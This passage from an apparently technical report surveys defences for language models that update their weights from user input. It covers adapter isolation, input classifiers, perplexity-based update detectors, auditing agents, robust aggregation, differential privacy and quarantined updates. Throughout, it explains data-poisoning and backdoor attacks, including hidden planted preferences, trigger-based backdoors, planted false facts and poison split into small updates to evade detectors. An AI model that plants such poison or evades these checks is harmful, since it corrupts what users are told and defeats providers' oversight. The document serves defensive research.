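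The GIFT system is designed for serving software that may be faulty or hostile. A small trusted program sits between that software and the graphics processors, and only this program can start calculations on them. It records which user owns each region of the processors' memory and updates the record as results appear, using an advance analysis of how data moves through each type of calculation. It refuses any calculation that would mix two users' data, and it encrypts results with their owner's key before returning them. GIFT reduced the number of requests that a fully loaded server could handle by at most 5 per cent. A stronger version, which also protects against the machine's own operating system, reduced it by up to 10.7 per cent. Neither version covers timing attacks or the correctness of answers, so GIFT would not detect a user's own poisoned write.

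The same bookkeeping could protect fast weights if each personal adapter carried its owner's label, as cached state already does. GIFT currently labels all model weights as shared, so any user's computation may read them. With owner labels, the trusted program would not run Bob's request on Anna's adapter. Weights trained on many people's text would not fit this scheme, because Shi and colleagues require every piece of private data to have exactly one owner. To keep such weights, a provider would have to exempt them from the check or give each user a separate part.

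## Checking inputs and updates before they are kept

Isolation does not protect a user's own weights or any part of the model that many users train together. In both cases, the provider has to decide which writes to keep, and it can check them at four points.

| Point of the check | What the provider can examine | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| The input | The text, its sender and its origin | How the text will move the weights |
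| The gradient | The size and direction of a change, and how it compares with other people's | Whether the text is true, and what many small changes add up to |
| The provisional weights | The model's answers after the change | Answers to questions that nobody thought to ask |
| The commit to a shared model | The combined effect of many updates | Who caused a problem, unless the provider kept the updates separate |

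### Screening the text

Feng and colleagues put a safety classifier, Qwen3Guard, in front of their simulated service. It judged each message on its own and ended the session at the first one it labelled unsafe. It stopped all 100 attack sequences before the final request, on average at message 6.56. By then the adapter had usually trained on five or six milder messages. That matters little if the service discards the adapter after the session, but a service that kept it would also have to undo those updates.

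The paper reports no false-alarm rate for the classifier, although it uses 400 sessions of harmless messages from real conversations to test another defence. If the classifier wrongly flagged one harmless message in a hundred, it would end about 10 per cent of harmless sessions of eleven messages (1 − 0.99¹¹). A provider could instead answer a flagged message as usual and skip the write. A false alarm would then mean only a missed chance to learn, so the provider could use a stricter filter on writes than on replies.

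The attack was easy to catch because its messages grew openly harmful and Feng and colleagues did not write them to get past a classifier. In their control experiment, most of the effect disappeared when the model was trained on harmless text about the same subject instead. For an attacker who wants unsafe compliance, the most effective text may therefore also be the easiest to recognise. An attacker with another aim can use text that breaks no content rule, such as "The pharmacy on Mill Road closes at noon" or praise for a brand of running shoe.

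In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) tested how well filtering protects against this kind of poison. They had a model with a hidden preference for a chosen subject, such as the United Kingdom, write short answers to everyday requests. They removed every answer that touched on the subject, trained other models on the rest, and asked those models to name their favourites. Models trained on clean answers almost never named the subject. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 mini named it, in per cent, after each of four treatments of the poisoned data.

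| Favoured subject | Random tenth removed | Filter that knew the attack | Every answer paraphrased | Classifier trained on the poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 66 | 46 | 32 | 34 |
| Ronald Reagan | 78 | 68 | 24 | 56 |
| Stalin | 59 | 55 | 22 | 0 |
| United Kingdom | 36 | 32 | 52 | 36 |

The second treatment used a language model that was given a full description of the attack and its target. It flagged at most 5.8 per cent of the poisoned answers, whereas a version given no information about the attack flagged 7.8 per cent of a clean set. The same filters caught every example of an older backdoor that relied on a nonsense word. Paraphrasing cut the effect by more than half for three of the four subjects, though it did less on the larger GPT-4.1. Draganov and colleagues call the reductions from the strongest defences marginal, which understates the paraphrasing result.

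The attacker in these experiments wrote whole answers and usually supplied the entire training set. Unlike the backdoors of Souly and colleagues, the effect depended on the share of poisoned examples rather than their number. Two thousand poisoned examples out of 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 out of 10,000. A single user contributing to a large pool of training data would therefore struggle to plant a preference this way, but an adapter trained mostly on one contaminated source might be vulnerable.

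Filters for harmful content also can't detect false claims. *Surprise Alone Learns Lies* (2026) describes a system that learns a claim only if it is new, uncontradicted and verified. To find contradictions, it compares the model's surprise at the claim with its surprise at its own answer. It holds the claim for review if the gap is 6 or more per token, which means each token of the claim is on average at least about 400 times less probable than a token of the model's answer. This check should protect well-known facts. But the model has no strong prediction for the closing time of a pharmacy on Mill Road, so a false time would probably pass this check, and only verification could catch it.

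The system scores both texts with the base model, which no user has changed. In a pilot, the researchers used the current adapter instead and held back 46 per cent of true claims, because the adapter had become overconfident about what it had recently learned. That version would also have helped an attacker, because once a falsehood was in the adapter, true claims that conflicted with it would look like contradictions.

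### Testing the weights after the write

Antonelli and colleagues propose a detector that ignores the training text and examines its effect. The provider keeps a private set of 100 harmful questions, each with the opening of a compliant answer. After an update, it measures how far the model's perplexity on each opening has fallen. If Dᵢ is the fall on question i, the detector computes

d = (mean of the Dᵢ) / (standard deviation of the Dᵢ)

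and rejects the update if d exceeds a threshold set separately for each model. On the four models tested, the thresholds lay between 0.56 and 0.91.

The researchers took five training steps on supplied examples, some harmful and some drawn from ordinary instructions and mathematics problems. They set each threshold on half of the updates and tested it on the other half. The detector caught every attack and wrongly flagged at most 2 per cent of harmless updates.

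Feng and colleagues applied the check to their 100 attack sessions on the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3. It flagged none of them, although 73 had succeeded. Even with the threshold recalibrated to allow up to 2 per cent false alarms, it caught none of the 50 attacks held back for testing.

The difference arises because d is the mean fall in perplexity divided by the standard deviation of the falls. Suppose the provider has four questions. If their perplexities fall by 8, 9, 10 and 9, the mean is 9, the standard deviation is 0.8 and d is 11. If they fall by 36, 0, 0 and 0, the mean is still 9, but the standard deviation is 18 and d is only 0.5. The detector therefore measures how consistent the falls are rather than how large they are. If the perplexity of one question out of n falls and the rest stay the same, d equals 1/√n, however large the fall. With 100 questions, d would be 0.1, and about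 38 perplexities would have to fall by the same amount to push d above this model's threshold of 0.77.

Antonelli and colleagues used supplied examples that made models comply with nearly every kind of harmful request, so all the perplexities fell together. The session attack mostly affected the request that it had prepared. The private set probably contained that request, since the attacks and the questions both came from the 100 harmful behaviours in JailbreakBench. But one question in a hundred can barely change d, and adding more questions would dilute its effect further. A provider could instead watch the largest fall on any single question, though harmless learning also shifts single answers.

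Feng and colleagues also scored each of the eleven updates separately and took the highest score. At the original threshold, this flagged 80 per cent of the attacks and 81 per cent of the harmless sessions. After they recalibrated the threshold to allow 10 per cent false alarms, it caught 6 of 50 attacks and flagged 6 of 200 harmless sessions. However, 59 of the 100 attacks also succeeded when the weights never changed, so no test of the weights can be expected to stop those.

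A broader test gives an investigator the training data and both versions of the model. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4, as the investigator, and it ended each audit with a risk score from 0 to 10. They ran 20 audits on each of eight models altered by published attacks and five harmless models. The attacks used data that ordinary content filters let through. The table shows the percentage of attacks the investigator caught with different tools.

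| What the auditor could use | At 1% false alarms | At 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Questions to both models | 1.4 | 6.9 |
| A benchmark of harmful requests | 19.4 | 29.4 |
| The training data | 23.1 | 43.1 |
| All of these and three further tools | 56.2 | 60.1 |

The data helped because several of the altered models behaved well until a request contained a certain trigger or arrived in a cipher, and an auditor who had found the trigger in the data could add it to the benchmark. The 56.2 per cent is fragile, though. Only 100 audits were of harmless models, so a 1 per cent false-alarm rate amounts to one false alarm. With no false alarms allowed, the full set of tools caught 6.2 per cent. Such an audit also takes many steps, so it is better suited to checking a nightly release than a write after every message.

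Draganov and colleagues also audited their poisoned models. Asking a model directly about its preferences raised suspicion in every evaluation of the simple attack, but also in 30 per cent of evaluations of a clean model. This questioning was substantially less effective when the preference appeared only after a trigger.

### Capping what one contributor can change

A provider that trains a shared model on many people's updates can limit each person's influence without judging what they wrote. It can clip each update, or take the median or trimmed mean of the values proposed for each weight. A trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest values and averages the rest, as *Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering* (2025) explains in its review of such rules.

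Suppose ten users each propose a change to one weight. In the first case, nine honest users propose 0.06, 0.07 and so on up to 0.14, and an attacker proposes 10. In the second, seven honest users propose 0.07, 0.08 and so on up to 0.13, and three attackers each propose 0.14. The honest proposals average 0.10 in both cases.

| Rule | One attacker proposing 10 | Three attackers proposing 0.14 |
|---|---|---|
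| Plain mean | 1.09 | 0.112 |
| Mean after clipping at 0.2 | 0.110 | 0.112 |
| Trimmed mean (one value dropped at each end) | 0.105 | 0.114 |
| Median | 0.105 | 0.115 |

Every rule except the plain mean neutralises the single extreme value. None of them helps against three attackers who submit modest values, and the median moves slightly further than the plain mean. A shift of 0.015 repeated every night adds up to 1.5 after a hundred nights. MedBN, the median defence for image classifiers, weakened in a similar way well before malicious images made up half the batch.

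*A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator* (2025) classes the median and trimmed mean as weak rules because attackers can bias their results more than those of the best possible rules. The paper also describes an attack on practical versions of stronger rules, in which the bias grows with the square root of the number of parameters. By that scaling, the bias would be about 360 times larger for a rank-16 adapter with 128,000 parameters than for a single weight.

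All these rules need separate updates from many people. A private session has one contributor, so its median is whatever that person supplied. The rules also can't run on a server that sees only the encrypted total. Updates from a user with unusual but honest needs, such as a speaker of a rare language, look much like outliers.

### Attackers who know the filter

Filters and caps tend to look effective when tested against attacks that weren't designed to get around them. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) studied defences that remove anomalous examples before training, including detectors based on an example's distance from its neighbours and on its training loss. The paper introduced three attacks whose poison had to pass such detectors. Adding 3 per cent of this poison raised a spam filter's error rate from 3 to 24 per cent,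 and a film-review classifier's from 12 to 29 per cent. Many older attacks failed against the same detectors, so a provider that had tested its filter only against those attacks would have thought it sound.

Robust averaging is also vulnerable to attackers who adapt to it. In *Stealth by Conformity* (2025), the attacker learns from the server's reactions and adjusts the balance between doing damage and resembling honest updates. This raised attack success by an average of 47 per cent against nine robust rules on two datasets.

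None of the tests on language models that learn in use has included an attacker who tries to evade detection. Feng and colleagues fixed their messages in advance, and Antonelli and colleagues say an attacker who learned or guessed their private questions could probably evade the detector. The 100 per cent detection rates in both studies were therefore measured against attackers who were not trying to hide.

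How quickly an attacker can adapt depends on what the service reveals. If the service ends the session right after a suspicious message, the attacker learns exactly which message triggered the check, whereas if it answers normally and silently skips the weight update, the attacker can only infer the decision from later replies. This is another reason to skip the update but still answer, although nobody seems to have measured how much that slows attackers down.

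### Differential privacy

Differential privacy sets a limit that holds whatever the attacker knows or tries. It requires randomness in training, so that the same data can produce many different models. A training method is ε-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record and any set S of possible models,

P(training on D gives a model in S) ≤ e^ε · P(training on D′ gives a model in S)

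Suppose D contains Anna Reed's sentence and D′ does not. Anything an attacker observes about the finished model is then at most e^ε times as likely with her sentence as without it. If the attacker starts out thinking there is a 50 per cent chance that she wrote the sentence, observing the model can raise that estimate to at most 52.5 per cent when ε is 0.1 and 95 per cent when ε is 3.

The same inequality restricts poisoning. Let S be the models that tell people the Mill Road pharmacy closes at noon, and suppose training on clean data produces one with probability P₀. An attacker who changes k records can make the changes one at a time, and each multiplies the probability by at most e^ε:

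Pₖ ≤ e^ε · Pₖ₋₁ ≤ … ≤ e^(kε) · P₀

Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, use this argument to prove that an attacker with k records can't cut the expected distance from their goal below e^(−kε) times its starting value. This limit weakens quickly as k or ε grows. The table gives the highest probability, in per cent, that the attacker could reach from a P₀ of 0.1 per cent.

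| ε | 1 record | 2 records | 10 records | 50 records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.27 | 15 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.74 | No limit | No limit |
| 3 | 2.0 | 40 | No limit | No limit |
| 8 | No limit | No limit | No limit | No limit |

An attacker who wants to raise the probability from 0.1 per cent to 50 per cent needs at least ln(500)/ε records, which is 63 when ε is 0.1, seven when it is 1 and three when it is 3. A real attack may need many more. The attacks that Ma and colleagues built did less damage than the theory permits, which suggests that the real protection is stronger than the proof guarantees.

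The usual method for neural networks, DP-SGD, clips the gradient of every record and adds random noise to the total of each batch. It achieves a slightly weaker guarantee, which adds a small probability δ to the right-hand side of the inequality. The δ accumulates as well, so the limit for k records becomes

Pₖ ≤ e^(kε) · P₀ + δ · (e^(kε) − 1) / (e^ε − 1)

Ma and colleagues point out that the attacker may then be able to reach the goal exactly, which the stricter version rules out.

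The definition of a record matters as much as ε. According to *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026), the developers of VaultGemma, a model originally trained with differential privacy, counted each run of 1,024 tokens as one record. The paper's own fine-tuning experiments count each document as one record. If a chat service counted each message as a record and Anna mentioned her illness in 200 messages, the exponent in her privacy guarantee would be 200ε. A provider can count everything from one account as a single record, but an attacker with 20 accounts still has 20 records.

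The noise reduces accuracy. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* fine-tuned a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model with and without differential privacy. Accuracy at sorting news articles fell from 92.6 per cent to 87.1 per cent with ε at 3, and to 87.4 with ε at 8. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, it fell from 87.2 per cent to 78.9 and 79.6 respectively. Most of the loss was already present at an ε of 8, so a provider gains little accuracy by choosing that weaker guarantee over an ε of 3. Even an ε of 3 gives almost no guaranteed protection against an attacker with more than two records.

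Differential privacy is also poorly suited to learning from one message at a time. The noise does less harm in a very large batch, because it is small compared with the sum of many gradients, but a service that updates its model after each query has a batch of one. Differential privacy would defeat the purpose of a personal adapter, since it prevents a model from learning much that only one person said. It makes more sense for components that many users share, as Schneider and colleagues propose.

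If users don't trust the server, their devices can add the noise before sending an update. *On Evaluating the Poisoning Robustness of Federated Learning under Local Differential Privacy* (2025) combined this with robust averaging. With a trimmed mean, accuracy in one setting was below 55 per cent before any attack. With another robust rule, damage became severe once more than 10 to 15 per cent of participants were hostile.

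### Holding updates in quarantine

A provider can delay deciding whether to keep an update. It can hold the update as a candidate, test the changed model with questions, release it to a few users first, and keep the previous weights in case something goes wrong.

*Surprise Alone Learns Lies* tests each candidate adapter on up to 200 questions, in batches of 25. If the answers show harm, the system restores saved copies of the adapter and the optimiser's state. If it restored only the adapter, Adam's running averages would keep pushing the weights in the direction of the rejected update for several more steps.

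The provider must also test the weights it will actually use. *Self-Generated Feedback Destabilizes Test-Time Training* (2026) describes a gate that checked 113 candidate updates, each computed from the same starting weights. All 113 passed, but adding them together did harm. If a weight should rise by 0.1, ten updates that each raise it by 0.1 may all be right on their own, but together they overshoot by 0.9. Testing each update on top of those already accepted avoided the large loss and kept about 56 per cent of the benefit of updating without a gate. There was no attacker, but one could exploit the same weakness by splitting a poisonous change into small parts that look harmless.

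Small test sets make a gate unreliable. *The Frontier Must Grow* (2026) describes a model that trained on problems it had set itself, with a gate that accepted any update that gained more answers than it lost on a set of test questions. The paper reports that this gate "filtered nothing". One accepted update had gained 25 answers and lost 19, a margin that chance alone would produce about 23 per cent of the time. That update did do better on a larger exam, by 99 to 55, but the gains of two others did not hold up. Totals also hid losses. At the third round of training, the new adapters got wrong between 14 and 30 per cent of the questions their predecessors had answered correctly, even though they had trained on all the same data and more.

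A planted falsehood is narrower still. If poison affects one subject in 10,000, a provider that asks 200 questions on random subjects has a 2 per cent chance of asking about the affected one. As with pooled votes, it would do better to ask about the subjects of the latest training text. It could also ask the questions whose answers are easiest to corrupt. Xu and colleagues estimate how easy this is for image classifiers by finding the smallest gradient step that makes a clean model give a particular wrong label, which requires neither the training data nor an actual attack.

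Private test questions also become less reliable as they are reused. *Certified Long-Horizon Code Agent Evolution via Validation-Gated Skill Optimization* (2026), which concerns coding agents' written skills, not their weights, notes that verdicts from one fixed test set influence later updates, and calculates how large the set must be to compensate. A hostile user can also learn a little about the questions from each accepted or rejected update. Providers should therefore replace the questions regularly.

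Some researchers build the check into training instead. *Defending Against Dormant Poisoning Attacks Across Language and Multimodal Agents* (2026) describes a defence that records the released model's safe behaviour, checks each update against this record before applying it, and penalises only updates likely to weaken that behaviour. Earlier defences penalised every update, which often made models refuse too much or perform worse.

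*Provably Safe Model Updates* (2025) describes a method that calculates a region of weights where a stated property is guaranteed to hold, and keeps all training inside it. The region must be large enough to leave room for learning. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) argues that benchmark reports, safety reviews and outside approvals apply to one exact set of weights, so any write voids them unless the provider can show that the change stays within proven bounds. The proof covers only the property that was stated mathematically, and nobody has managed to state a property such as "tells the truth about pharmacies" that way.

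Releasing an update in stages limits the damage from any poisoning that earlier checks missed, but it is a poor way to detect it. If 300 people a day ask about the Mill Road pharmacy and the provider gives the new model to 1 per cent of users, about three of them a day will be told the wrong time, and they will probably assume it is an ordinary mistake.

### What the checks cost

Suppose one session in 10,000 is hostile, and a detector catches every hostile session but also wrongly flags 2 per cent of the harmless ones. It then flags about 200 harmless sessions for every hostile one. Having a person review each flagged session would be expensive, but a service that simply declines to learn from them loses about 2 per cent of its material.

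False alarms lose more training text than their rate suggests, because they are not random. Anomaly filters reject text that the model predicts badly, which is the only text that Hu and colleagues' rule trains on. A service that used both, training only on text with a surprise above 3 and rejecting anything above 5, would learn only from the narrow band between them.

Some true reports look the same as false ones. If the Mill Road pharmacy really does start closing at noon on Fridays, the first customer to say so will type the same sentence an attacker would have typed a month earlier. The text, the gradient and the model's new answer will all be the same, and a test that still lists the old closing time, "six", as the correct answer will reject the correction. The provider can ask the pharmacy or wait until several unconnected people report the change, but until then the model will keep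 giving the old time.
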